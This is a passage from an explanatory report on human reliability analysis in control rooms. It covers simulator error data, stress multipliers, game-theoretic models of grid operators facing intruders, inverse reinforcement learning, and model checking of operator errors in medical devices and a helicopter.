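| Check an indicator | 6 of 1,370 (0.44%) | 0 of 1,417 | 22 of 1,754 (1.3%) | 10 of 1,786 (0.56%) | 19 of 9,572 (0.20%) |
| Operate a simple control | 2 of 1,342 (0.15%) | 2 of 1,323 (0.15%) | 9 of 963 (0.93%) | 8 of 1,041 (0.77%) | 37 of 2,762 (1.3%) |
| Adjust a control continually | 22 of 44 (50%) | 15 of 43 (35%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) | 1 of 128 (0.78%) | 29 of 556 (5.2%) |
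| Identify the plant's overall state | Not measured | Not measured | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 197 (0.51%) |

Across all tasks, students made errors about 1.5 times as often as operators on Rancor and 3.2 times as often on the CNS. Expertise had little effect on errors with simple controls but a large effect on errors in identifying the plant's state. Students are therefore reasonable substitutes for operators in studies of simple controls, but not in studies of diagnosis.

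Error rates also depend on the simulator. Licensed operators on Rancor, a simplified simulator, failed at continual adjustment about seven times as often as crews in full-scope simulators, but failed at simple controls about a ninth as often. Park and colleagues hope to infer full-scope error rates from simplified simulators. They will need a separate conversion factor for each kind of task, because a single factor would make some of the estimates worse.

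In SHEEP, when students let an automatic system raise the reactor's power, many stopped monitoring the core temperature, which they had to keep below a limit. Park and colleagues estimate that students were about four times as likely to make an error on tasks involving automation as on manual ones, although the result is significant only at the 90 percent level. They found no significant difference for licensed operators. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a later study by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, found that more automation did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios, participants felt more hurried when the system acted unless they objected than when it waited for their consent.

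### What "stress" covers

Stress covers several conditions that affect people differently, including time pressure, workload, threat, fatigue and surprise. Many HRA methods nevertheless treat it as a single factor with two or three levels.

Time pressure is the feeling of having too little time, which is distinct from the time actually available. FirstEnergy's operators had little time but did not feel hurried because they were unaware of the danger. In laboratory experiments, people with a deadline usually answer faster and less accurately, though the loss of accuracy can be small if the pressure is moderate. In 1988 the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson found that people choosing between gambles responded to time pressure first by working faster and, when it was severe, also by looking at less information and switching to simpler rules. Their computer simulations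 showed that a simple rule can lead to better choices than a thorough one that the deadline interrupts. This supports Simon's view that satisficing is a sensible response to limits, provided that the simple rule suits the situation.

Workload is the best measured of the five in control rooms. In the HuREX data, Kim, Chang and colleagues found that crews with an urgent additional task made about 4.5 times as many errors in gathering information, with the probability of an error rising from 0.00043 to about 0.002. This situation typically occurs early in an emergency, when the crew is still working out the overall state of the plant.

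Errors do not always increase with difficulty. Chang and colleagues sorted SACADA's diagnosis tasks by the number of adverse conditions. The unsatisfactory rate was 0.3 percent with none, 0.6 percent with one and 9 percent with two, but fell to 0.8 percent (1 in 130) with three or more. The researchers had expected the rate to rise slowly at first, steeply past a threshold, and then slowly again. They suggest several explanations, including that crews take more care when a task is plainly difficult. Another possibility is that a single hard exercise, which every crew at the plant had to run, accounts for most of the 12 failures in the group with two adverse conditions. Counting adverse conditions is also a crude measure of difficulty, because a noisy room and a misleading instrument each count as one.

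Threat is harder to study, since researchers cannot put people in real danger. In 1971, Gershon Weltman and colleagues seated volunteers in a pressure chamber and led them to believe that the pressure was rising, although it was not. The volunteers did as well as a comparison group at a task in the centre of their view, but noticed fewer lights at the edge. Psychologists call this attentional narrowing. It may help an operator whose main display is correct, but it is dangerous when the evidence that would correct a wrong diagnosis is on another panel. A 2016 meta-analysis by Grant Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking, which an operator needs to abandon a first diagnosis. The experiments in this field mostly use mild stressors, such as public speaking or ice-cold water.

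Fatigue produces a different pattern of errors. In a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 articles on short-term sleep loss, Julian Lim and David Dinges found that lapses in simple attention increased greatly, while the effect on reasoning accuracy was small and not statistically significant. A tired operator is therefore more likely to miss a change on a quiet night than to draw the wrong conclusion from a reading. Using a single fatigue multiplier for both kinds of error would hide this difference.

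Surprise can undermine skills that people have practised. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well and much alike when the events came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same events came unexpectedly. The Boeing 737 MAX crews faced an unexpected failure and a possible crash at once, so we cannot separate the effects of surprise and threat on their responses.

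The Yerkes–Dodson law, often cited as evidence that moderate stress improves performance, is a weak basis for setting the workload of a control room. It comes from a 1908 experiment in which mice learned to tell two boxes apart while receiving electric shocks, and moderate shocks worked best on difficult versions of the task. The studies of time pressure give better support for the more modest claim that moderate pressure need not do much harm.

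### Where the stress multipliers came from

Most stress multipliers in HRA go back to Swain and Guttmann's 1983 THERP handbook. For experienced operators under moderately high stress, the handbook multiplies the error probability by two for step-by-step tasks and by five for tasks requiring continual judgement. Under extreme stress, it multiplies the probability by five for step-by-step tasks and sets it at 0.25 for tasks requiring judgement. It also doubles the probability under very low workload, because bored operators are less alert.

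Swain and Guttmann chose these values by judgement. For extreme stress, they drew on two sets of military research. In one, American bomber crews described real emergencies in flight, and about one in six of their critical actions was ineffective or harmful. In the other, army recruits believed that shells were falling close to them, and up to a third fled instead of doing the task that would have stopped the shelling. Neither group resembles a nuclear crew following written procedures in a protected control room, but both feared being killed, which people in simulators do not.

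Later methods kept similar multipliers. SPAR-H uses 2 and 5, and Boring and Blackman trace its multipliers largely to THERP. EMBRACE uses 2.5 and 5. Kim, Kim and colleagues give no source for these values, which do not appear to come from HuREX. In an earlier paper on the HuREX data, Kim, Chang and colleagues list the conditions that had a statistically significant effect on errors, and stress is not among them. For exceptional circumstances, they suggest borrowing multipliers from existing HRA methods.

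Stress may still increase errors even though it is not on that list, because HuREX analysts determine the conditions from the scenario, the procedure and the task, none of which reveals how an operator feels. The list does show that EMBRACE's stress weights do not have the same empirical support as its base error rates, although both appear in the same calculation.

The NRC instead collected published error data from many fields to support its newer methods. The resulting weights distinguish some kinds of stress, and in the feed-and-bleed example they were 1.2 for emotional stress and 3 for time pressure. An analyst using SPAR-H might have multiplied the error probability by 5 for extreme stress. The difference is large enough to change which failure dominates a fault tree.

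The effect of such a choice is easy to overlook once it is built into a model. Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, applied the Phoenix method to the Ethiopian Airlines crash. In their calculation, high stress and degraded attention raised the probability of one error in holding the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008. The calculation applies general multipliers to a particular cockpit, so it is not evidence that stress affected the pilots that much.

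Measuring a multiplier directly takes a lot of data. Suppose an error normally happens once in 1,000 opportunities and stress doubles the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 opportunities with stress and as many without. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) reports that SACADA had about 25,000 opportunities in total by 2018. If the normal rate is 1 in 100, close to SACADA's average, 2,300 in each group would be enough. Researchers could therefore use training records to measure the workload and time-pressure multipliers for common errors, but would struggle to do so for rare ones.

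For now, a stress multiplier of two or five is a reasonable assumption for testing how much a fault model's result depends on the operator. The measured multiplier of 4.5 for an urgent additional task is similar, but it applies to extra work while gathering information and does not measure the effect of fear.

### What a simulator leaves out

Chang and Franklin recommend adjusting simulator error rates before using them for real accidents, because stress, crew composition and the standard for success may all differ. They do not offer a general correction factor, and it is not obvious whether such a factor should raise or lower the rates.

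Crews in a simulator know that something will go wrong within the hour, so they watch the instruments more closely than they would at the end of an uneventful night shift and are more willing to believe an alarm. No one will die if they fail, and they have no expensive plant to protect, so they may start feed and bleed more readily than the supervisor at Davis-Besse did. These differences make simulator error rates too low. But instructors also fill a session with more faults than a real shift is likely to have, and they penalise harmless delays, which makes the rates too high.

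Simulator records also contain little data on the worst conditions. Kim, Chang and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not cover large earthquakes or fires in the control room. Like the 1 in 20 in the small chemical plant, an error rate averaged over routine exercises can be far too low for the situations that matter most.

Data from real accidents avoid the artificial conditions of a simulator, and the NRC tried to use them. Before SACADA, it ran the Human Event Repository and Analysis project, in which specialists reconstructed about one serious event a month from inspection reports. The repository held about 20 events when the project ended in 2011. These events are useful for understanding why operators made errors, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the NRC selected events with significant human performance problems and had no count of the times when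 operators in the same conditions did the right thing.

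## A grid operator who reasons one step ahead

Error rates from simulators and past accidents describe control rooms that already exist. A designer who wants to know how operators would cope with a new generator or an unfamiliar threat can instead specify what the operator wants, sees and remembers, and calculate which actions follow. *Cyber-Physical Security* (Backhaus, Bent and colleagues, 2013) does this for a short stretch of power grid that an intruder may have partly taken over. The modelled operator has to keep the voltage steady without knowing whether anyone is interfering.

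### A line with three nodes

The model represents a distribution line, which carries power from a substation to customers. Node 1 is the substation, where the operator can raise or lower the voltage by adjusting a transformer. Node 2 stands for all the customers, and node 3 is a generator at the far end. Voltages are fractions of the nominal value, so the target is 1. In the simplified equations, the voltage changes along each segment in proportion to the power flowing through it:

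V₂ = V₁ − 0.03 × (P₁ + Q₁)

V₃ = V₂ − 0.03 × (P₂ + Q₂)

P₁ and Q₁ are the real and reactive power flowing from node 1 to node 2, and P₂ and Q₂ are the flows from node 2 to node 3. Once a minute the operator can raise V₁ by 0.02, lower it by 0.02 or leave it alone. The operator's goal takes the form of a reward, which is highest when both voltages are on target:

R = −((V₂ − 1) / 0.05)² − ((V₃ − 1) / 0.05)².

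The permitted deviation is 0.05, so a node at the edge of its range incurs a penalty of one point, and a node halfway to the edge incurs a quarter of a point.

Suppose the customers draw 1.4 units of real power and 0.7 of reactive power, while the generator supplies 1 unit of real power. With V₁ at 1.00, the customers' voltage is 0.967, the generator's is 0.997, and the reward is −0.44. Raising V₁ to 1.02 improves the reward to −0.18. Raising it further to 1.04 overshoots and lowers the reward to −0.57.

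The operator sees all three voltages and the flow leaving the substation, but not the generator's output. The intruder, if there is one, controls the generator's reactive power and uses it to push the customers' voltage out of range.

The operator judges from memory whether an intruder is present. When the operator raises the voltage at the substation, the voltage at the generator should normally rise too. In an earlier version of the model, Lee, Wolpert and colleagues (2012), in *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning*, scored each recent minute +1 if the two voltages moved in the same direction and −1 if they moved in opposite directions, then averaged the scores. Backhaus and colleagues let the older scores fade gradually, so the operator remembers one number instead of a full history. A number near 1 suggests a normal day, and a number near −1 suggests that something else is moving the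 voltage. An operator who leaves the transformer alone gains no new evidence.

### Level-k reasoning

An operator who picks one of three actions each minute has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sequences over 100 minutes, too many for a person to compare. The simulated operator instead chooses a policy once, at the start. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each combination of current readings, previous action and memory.

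The operator's best policy depends on what the intruder will do, which depends in turn on what the intruder expects of the operator. Level-k reasoning avoids this circularity by starting with a level-0 player, who follows a fixed rule without considering the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player the best response to a level-1 opponent, and so on. A level-1 operator thinks one step ahead in reasoning about the opponent, not in time, and still seeks the best average reward over the whole run.

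Lee and colleagues wrote a rule by hand for the level-0 grid operator, who brings the average of V₂ and V₃ as close to 1 as possible in the next minute and ignores everything after that. Many studies assume that level-0 players act at random, but Lee and colleagues rejected this for grid operators because they have training.

The same researchers cite experiments that put people between levels 1 and 2, though they do not claim that people consciously reason this way. More recent evidence is consistent with that range. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked laboratory subjects for their strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and their beliefs about other people's strategies. They classified a substantial fraction of them as level 1 or level 2, and found that cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels. If this carries over to control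 rooms, a single level will not describe both trainees and veterans.

### Expecting an intruder

Backhaus and colleagues found the level-1 policy by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error over many simulated runs. They trained one simulated operator this way on normal conditions only and another on runs in which an intruder was present half the time.

The two operators behaved much alike for the first 50 minutes of the test, before an intruder appeared. After that, the operator trained on normal conditions kept correcting every small deviation, and the voltage repeatedly left its range. The other operator had learned not to correct them and held V₁ fairly steady. The customers' voltage stayed within its range throughout, and the generator's left its range only briefly. As in Spain in 2025, a response suited to a familiar problem made a new one worse.

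The researchers then varied how often the intruder appeared in training, from 1 percent of runs to all of them. Operators trained with an intruder in fewer than 10 percent of runs performed poorly, and performance levelled off from 20 percent upwards. This pattern is mostly a limit of the algorithm, which encountered too few intruders at low frequencies to learn much about how to respond. It does not show how suspicious a human operator should be. But instructors face a similar difficulty, because a crew that practised rare events only as often as they happen would hardly practise them at all.

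Backhaus and colleagues report results only for a level-1 operator against a level-0 intruder. Lee and colleagues had tested more combinations, with an operator who knew that an intruder was present. Their level-1 operator did much better than the level-0 operator against the level-0 intruder it had trained against, but little if any better against a level-1 intruder. A level-2 operator, trained against the level-1 intruder, did better against it. A designer who tests a control room against one kind of opponent should therefore not assume that the result holds for others.

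### The price of a larger generator

The 2013 model was meant to compare designs. A larger generator supplies more energy, but an intruder who controls it can also disturb the voltage more. Backhaus and colleagues valued the energy at $80 per megawatt-hour. They used an estimate of $300 per disturbance for the cost of poor voltage to each sensitive customer, such as a factory with computer-controlled machinery, and assumed one such customer on the line.

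With a 1 percent chance of an intruder, the operator's reward fell by about 0.006 points a minute for each additional megawatt of generator capacity. The hourly cost per megawatt is therefore

0.006 × $300 × 60 = $108.

This exceeds the $80 the energy is worth, so on these figures the extra capacity does more harm than good. The generator would break even if a disturbance cost $222 instead of $300. In the model, the operator's performance also fell sharply once the generator's capacity passed 1.5 units or the customers' demand passed 1.9. These thresholds could be useful to a planner even if the dollar figures are wrong.

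The dollar figures are doubtful because the conversion treats every lost point as a disturbance, including points lost while both voltages are within their permitted range. In the example above, with V₁ at 1.02, neither voltage is more than 2 percent off target and no customer would notice anything. At $300 a point, the loss of 0.18 points a minute would still be counted as about $3,300 an hour. A fault model would need a count of the minutes in which the voltage leaves its range.

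### Errors that depend on what is at stake

The operator in this model goes wrong mainly because of limited sight and memory and a simplified picture of the opponent. People also choose badly when they have the facts in front of them. Economists and machine-learning researchers often represent this with the softmax rule, in which the probability of choosing an action a grows with its utility U(a), its value to the person choosing:

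P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the best action becomes certain.

Suppose the operator has two possible actions, and one is better by 1 unit of utility. With β = 3, the operator chooses the worse one 4.7 percent of the time, and with β = 1, 27 percent of the time. If the difference is 2 units, the error rate at β = 3 falls to 0.25 percent. The rule predicts that the more utility an error loses, the rarer it is. A fixed failure rate is the same however much utility is lost, and shaping factors adjust it for working conditions.

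The three settings of V₁ in the earlier example show the same pattern. If the operator considers only the next minute and β is 10, the softmax rule gives a 91 percent chance of choosing 1.02, a 7 percent chance of choosing 1.00 and a 2 percent chance of choosing 1.04, the worst setting.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists usually interpret the randomness as the observer's ignorance. On this view, the person always takes the action that seems best, but has reasons the observer cannot see. If those reasons follow a certain bell-like distribution, the choices follow softmax exactly. An analyst building a fault model may therefore record an action as a random error when the operator was responding to something they knew.

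The softmax rule fails when the operator misreads the situation. If a faulty display makes the worse action look better by 1 unit, an operator with β = 3 chooses it 95 percent of the time, while a normally less reliable operator with β = 1 chooses it 73 percent of the time. Raising the stakes does not help, because it makes the wrong action look even more attractive.

Suppose the display is misleading in 1 case out of 10 and β is 3, so the overall error rate is 14 percent. An analyst who assumes that the display is always correct would infer a β of about 1.8 from that rate, and would predict that doubling the stakes would cut it to 2.5 percent. It would fall only to 10 percent, because nearly all the remaining errors come from the misleading display. Calculating utilities from what the operator believes avoids this mistake, and it requires modelling the display as well as the choice.

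*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) warns that the softmax rule is too simple a model of people and could lead to systematically flawed inferences from real data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions. Like Simon's theory, the rule explains little about slips.

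### When the attacker is the one with limits

Sanjab and Saad (2016), in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, apply bounded rationality to the operator's opponent. In their test network of six transmission lines, an attacker tries to disconnect one line, and the operator can protect one. The operator knows exactly what losing each line would cost, but the attacker may not. A level-0 attacker picks a line at random, a level-1 attacker judges lines by how much power they carry, and a level-2 attacker knows the true costs.

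Under classical game theory, the operator should choose at random among the lines, with probabilities that make the expected loss about $110,240 whichever line the attacker picks. Sanjab and Saad show that an operator who can guess the mix of attackers should choose differently. They report large gains, which shrink as sophisticated attackers become more common, but the reported gains do not follow from the paper's own table of payoffs. In the comparison below, a ratio of 0.5 means each level of attacker is half as common as the level below it.

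| Ratio between levels | Best line to protect | Expected loss | Gain reported | Gain from the payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Line 1 | $94,300 | 78% | 14% |
| 1 | Line 3 | $95,800 | 67% | 13% |
| 5 | Line 3 | $57,100 | 55% | 48% |

On the recalculated figures, the gain is largest when most attackers are sophisticated. This makes sense because a level-2 attacker in this model always targets the costliest line, which makes it easier to anticipate than a random attacker. The gain comes with a risk that the classical strategy avoids. An operator who protects line 1 because they expect a naive attacker loses about $142,300 if the attacker is level-2.

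This model contributes little as a model of a fallible operator, because its operator is fully informed and calculates perfectly. By contrast, FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 did not know which of their own lines were in service. Sanjab and Saad's method would be more useful for a fault model if it were reversed, so that an operator with a distorted picture of the costs faced an attacker or an ordinary run of faults.

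### The missing data on operators

None of these grid models was fitted to operators' behaviour. Lee and colleagues say that a designer should base the operator's memory on expert knowledge or interviews, but that they simply proposed a measure. They also wrote the level-0 rule themselves, and every higher level builds on it. The finding that an operator who expects an intruder holds the voltage therefore describes an algorithm with a particular goal and memory, and is a good hypothesis to test on people in a simulator.

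In inverse reinforcement learning, an analyst fits a model to records of real decisions by inferring the goals that best explain them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their biases. They describe a person as a set of goals combined with a "planner", the process that turns goals into actions, including all its flaws. For any set of goals, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

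An operator who keeps the voltage close to target may want a steady voltage and be good at achieving it. The operator may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want an unsteady voltage and always choose the worst way of getting it. All three accounts predict the same actions, so no amount of further observation can distinguish them. The softmax rule has a small version of this problem because β and U appear only as a product. A β of 3 with a utility gap of 1 gives the same choices as a β of 1 with a gap of 3, and reversing the sign of both β and U also leaves the choices unchanged.

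Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not separate a sensible account of a person's behaviour from one that reverses both the goals and the planner. Describing the reversal takes only a few extra words, so the two accounts are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is probably more complicated than some of the absurd ones. This is less convincing, since a sensible account can be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate what a person does. The reversed account remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

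The problem has practical consequences at a plant like Davis-Besse, where the shift supervisor held off from feed and bleed while the crew restarted the pumps. The supervisor may have wanted above all to protect the core and been too optimistic about the pumps, or may have judged the pumps correctly and put a high value on not contaminating the containment building. Both explanations fit the delay, but a designer needs to know which is true, because a better display of the pumps' condition would change the supervisor's behaviour under the first and might not under the second.

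### Replies to the objection

A designer who only wants to predict what operators will do in an existing control room can avoid the problem, because all the competing accounts make the same predictions there. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) applies standard statistical models, which include no goals, to logs from a simulated formaldehyde plant to predict whether people will respond correctly to alarms. But such predictions are least reliable when the designer changes something that has never varied before. Rawat and Rust argue for inferring goals with an example from Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past data could not show what a cut would do. Researchers instead estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their response. A new generator or an AI adviser puts a control room designer in a similar position.

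Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people plausibly want and how rational they are. For grid operators, some of these are easy to defend. Operators have written procedures and voltage limits, and a designer can safely assume that they are not trying to cause a blackout. Such assumptions rule out the perverse accounts, but they don't settle the realistic dispute over how much weight an operator gives to safety, cost or avoiding blame.

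Specifying the form of the bias in advance further narrows the range of goals that could explain an operator's behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) assumes that people undervalue the future in particular ways, and works out exactly how much an observer could learn about their goals. The result holds only if the assumed form is right.

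### Fitting the models to people

Recent studies have begun to estimate goals and limits together. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let how far people look ahead vary with the situation, partly because earlier experiments had found that time pressure shortens planning. They used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. Their method correctly predicted 65 percent of actions in the first task and 72 percent in the second, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. This improvement suggests that a simulated grid operator's planning horizon should also shrink under pressure, which it does not do in the 2013 model.

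*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot controller that estimates, during a shared task, which level of level-k reasoning best matches its human partner. It has so far been tested only in simulation. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers from software and IT jobs each defended a six-node network for 40 rounds. These workers are closer to operators than most laboratory subjects are, but they did not run a plant and had not been trained to run one.

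In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, a study at the chemical company Dow, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analysed 70 production plans that working professionals had made for a plant with eight products. They listed seven things the planners might care about, such as the cost of holding stock, the risk of shortages and the length of production cycles. They used 50 of the plans to find the weights on these seven things that made the planners' choices look as close to optimal as possible, and tested the weights on the other 20.

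The cost of holding stock, the only factor easy to express in money, received a weight of zero. Avoiding shortages and keeping cycles regular mattered far more. The researchers turned their results into 11 statements about how planners think and showed them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. This is a weak check, since it relied on one person's account and the list of possible goals had itself come from an interview with a planner. Planners also have hours or days to decide, and nobody's safety depends on a decision within ten minutes.

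One of the two errors shows how a goal can be misread from behaviour. The fitted weights implied that planners balance running the plant continuously against keeping stock within its limits, but the expert said they almost never stop the plant to control stock. The historical plans contained a few short gaps in production, which probably had causes outside the model, and the method fitted them as if they reflected a preference. In a fault model, the same mistake would give simulated operators a willingness to shut down that real operators do not have.

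## Checking a design against every small departure from procedure

Instead of guessing at operators' goals, an analyst can ask the narrower question of whether a small departure from the correct procedure could cause an accident. Model checking can answer this without error probabilities. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain how it works in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. The analyst describes a system as a set of variables and rules for how they change, and states a property that must always hold. A program then checks the property in every state the system can reach. If the property fails in any state, the program returns a counterexample listing the steps that led to the failure. If it never fails, the program has proved the property for the model, but not for a real system that the model describes badly.

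### Adding errors to a correct task

Engineers mostly use model checking on computer hardware and software. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) applies it to a system whose human operator makes mistakes. The example is a radiation therapy machine based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s.

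The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam. For deeper tissue it uses X-rays, which need about 100 times as much current. In X-ray treatment, the machine moves a spreader into the beam to weaken it and spread it evenly. Firing at X-ray power without the spreader can kill the patient. The operator presses X or E to choose the treatment, Enter to confirm the data on the screen, and B to fire once the machine shows that the beam is ready. The Up key returns to the previous screen.

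The analyst first writes down the correct task in a notation called the Enhanced Operator Function Model, which divides activities hierarchically into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a key. Conditions specify when an activity may start, when it repeats and when it is complete. For example, the firing activity can start only when the screen is waiting to fire. The operator then either presses B, if the beam is ready, or presses Up to go back.

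A program then lets the operator skip or repeat each key press, or press any other key. These options come from Erik Hollnagel's 1993 classification of errors by what an observer would see. A counter stops the operator from making more errors than the analyst allows. Errors can combine. For example, an operator who skips a step and performs it later has reversed the order. The model has no clock, so it leaves out actions that are too early or too late.

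The safety property is

G ¬(beam fires ∧ power is at X-ray level ∧ spreader is out of place),

where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

### One wrong key

With no errors allowed, the model checker visited 1,648 states in less than a second and found no violation. With one error allowed, it took 44 seconds to find the following sequence, for a patient who needs the electron beam.

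| Operator's action | Spreader | Beam power |
|---|---|---|
| Presses X instead of E | Moves into place | X-ray level |
| Sees the wrong data and presses Up | In place | X-ray level |
| Presses E | Moves out of place | Still at X-ray level, about to change |
| Confirms the correct data with Enter | Out of place | Still at X-ray level |
| Sees that the beam is ready and presses B | Out of place | Fires at X-ray level |

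The operator makes one error, notices it and corrects it as the procedure requires, and the correction creates the danger. Human reliability analysis usually treats such a correction as reducing risk. A fault tree that required both a wrong key and a failure to notice it would miss this sequence.

Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the machine shows the beam as ready only once the power is at the correct level. The property then held with up to four errors. It probably holds for any number, because the safeguard no longer depends on the operator. An analyst could check this by letting the modelled operator press any key at any time.

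The case is stronger evidence that the search works than evidence that it would have prevented the Therac-25 deaths. The hazard closely resembles a known fault in that machine, and the researchers had included the slow change of power in their model. A designer who assumed the power changed instantly would have found nothing wrong.

### How the search grows

With one permitted error, the redesigned machine had 114,708 states, about 70 times as many as the original machine with no permitted errors, and the check took 47 seconds. The researchers also tested tasks of only one or two actions, with up to eight errors and 16 available actions. In these tests, the number of states and the run time grew roughly exponentially with the number of permitted errors, and the largest test exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. The number of states for the therapy machine also grew exponentially,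 but checking it with four permitted errors was still well within the computer's capacity.

The number of possible error sequences grows quickly with the number of errors allowed. In a hypothetical ten-step procedure where each step can go wrong in six ways, there are 60 ways to make one error, 1,620 ways to make errors at two steps, and about 272,000 ways to make errors at four. Many of these sequences pass through the same states, which reduces the computation somewhat. Bolton and colleagues recommend starting with a limit of one error and raising it until the analyst has learned enough or the model is too large for the computer to check.

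### Lapses of attention

In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass instead generated errors from a cognitive cause. Their modelled operator fails to attend to the conditions for an activity, and so skips the whole activity, repeats it or starts it at the wrong time. They tested this on a pump that hospital patients use to give themselves pain medication. A practitioner programs the dose, the minimum delay between doses and the hourly limit.

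One lapse was enough to cause a wrong prescription. The practitioner did not change the delay and accepted the incorrect value already on the screen. Bolton and Bass tried two remedies. One was a pump that would not start until the practitioner had reviewed the prescription, and the other was training the practitioner to review it. Both worked when the practitioner made one lapse but failed with two. With the modified pump, the practitioner overlooked the delay when entering the prescription and again when reviewing it.

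The model counts this as two errors, but they are hardly independent, because the same person overlooks the same number twice. Under THERP's high level of dependence, the second failure would follow the first at least half the time. A design that passes with one permitted error may therefore be little safer than one that fails. Likewise, when a crew misunderstands the state of a plant and takes five wrong actions as a result, the counter records five errors, although they have a single cause.

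The pump is also harder to fix than the therapy machine, which can check its own power level. The pump has no independent record of the prescription, so both remedies rely on the practitioner to catch the error. Bolton and Bass saw no clear way to prevent the two-lapse failures.

### Classifying errors by where they leave the task

The therapy machine and pain pump studies used different kinds of error, and neither method could find the hazard the other found. In *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* (2019), Bolton, Molinaro and Houser combined the two methods using a taxonomy based on where a person departs from the task. Every activity and action in the model is ready, executing or done. Most errors are wrong moves between these states, and the rest are wrong values or targets. The table gives hypothetical examples for the pain pump.

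| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | An activity starts when it should not | Starting treatment before setting the hourly limit |
| Omission | An activity ends when it should not | Leaving the delay at the wrong value |
| Restart | An activity begins again when it should not | Going back to the first digit halfway through entering a dose |
| Delay | An activity does not start or finish when it should | Staying on the dose screen after entering the dose |
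| Substitution | The operator enters a wrong value or uses the wrong control | Entering the delay as the dose |
| Misremembrance | The operator remembers a wrong value or confuses two values | Recalling another patient's prescription |

With one error allowed, the new method found the known hazards in both devices and confirmed that the earlier redesigns removed them. Checking the therapy machine took less than three seconds. Checking the pump took about three and a half hours for the original design and three hours for the redesign, for which the model checker visited 1.2 billion states.

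Bolton and colleagues report that the number of states grew linearly with the number of permitted errors in three test tasks. This is plausible because the error counter is the only variable the method adds, so each further error adds at most one more copy of the rest of the model. However, the trend line for the largest task gives minus 60 million states when no errors are permitted, so the true curve must bend upward over part of its range. The growth is still much slower than with the 2012 method.

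The third case was an Apache helicopter whose pilots fly between targets on both sides of a border, request clearance by radio and fire on hostile targets. The safety property was that they never fire at a target on the friendly side. It held when the pilots made no errors. The researchers then ran 56 checks over 34 hours, allowing errors at only one point in the task at a time. They found 39 errors that could lead to friendly fire.

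These 39 errors fall into ten patterns. In the most common (23 errors), the pilot does something else instead of requesting clearance. In another (six errors), the pilot remembers the wrong location and gets clearance to fire based on it. This matches real friendly-fire incidents, and Bolton and colleagues present the match as evidence that the method is valid. The evidence is limited because they took their description of the pilots' tasks from a report that also documents such incidents. They had no helicopter to test the other patterns on.

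### Likely errors and absurd ones

In another of the ten patterns, the pilot fires by mistake. This is obviously dangerous even without a model checker, but the method gives it the same weight as a misremembered location. Almost any system will fail if an analyst permits enough errors, because a pilot can always crash an aircraft. A failure that needs only one or two errors is more informative, especially if the steps leading to it look harmless.

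The method's main advantage is that it generates wrong actions the analyst has not listed, although it can use only the actions in the model. For example, a model of a cash machine will not include inserting a card upside down unless the analyst has described the card's orientation.

An analyst can remove errors that seem unrealistic and run the search again. Bolton and Bass did this with the pump, after the first failures found with two lapses involved a practitioner mistaking one screen for a very different one. Removing such errors makes the results more useful, but the results then depend again on the analyst's judgement about what people might do. Analysts should be slow to dismiss an error as absurd, because an error-forcing context, in ATHEANA's sense, can make it look right to the person making it.

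In *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* (2017), Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues studied people who work beside industrial robots. They limited the number of errors and traced each one to a lack of skill, attention or vigour. They chose not to use probabilities, partly because they had no realistic data and partly because they wanted a safeguard against every error that safety engineers consider relevant, however rare. This is sensible when safeguards are as cheap as the therapy machine's readiness check, but a designer with 39 dangerous errors and a limited budget needs some way to rank them.

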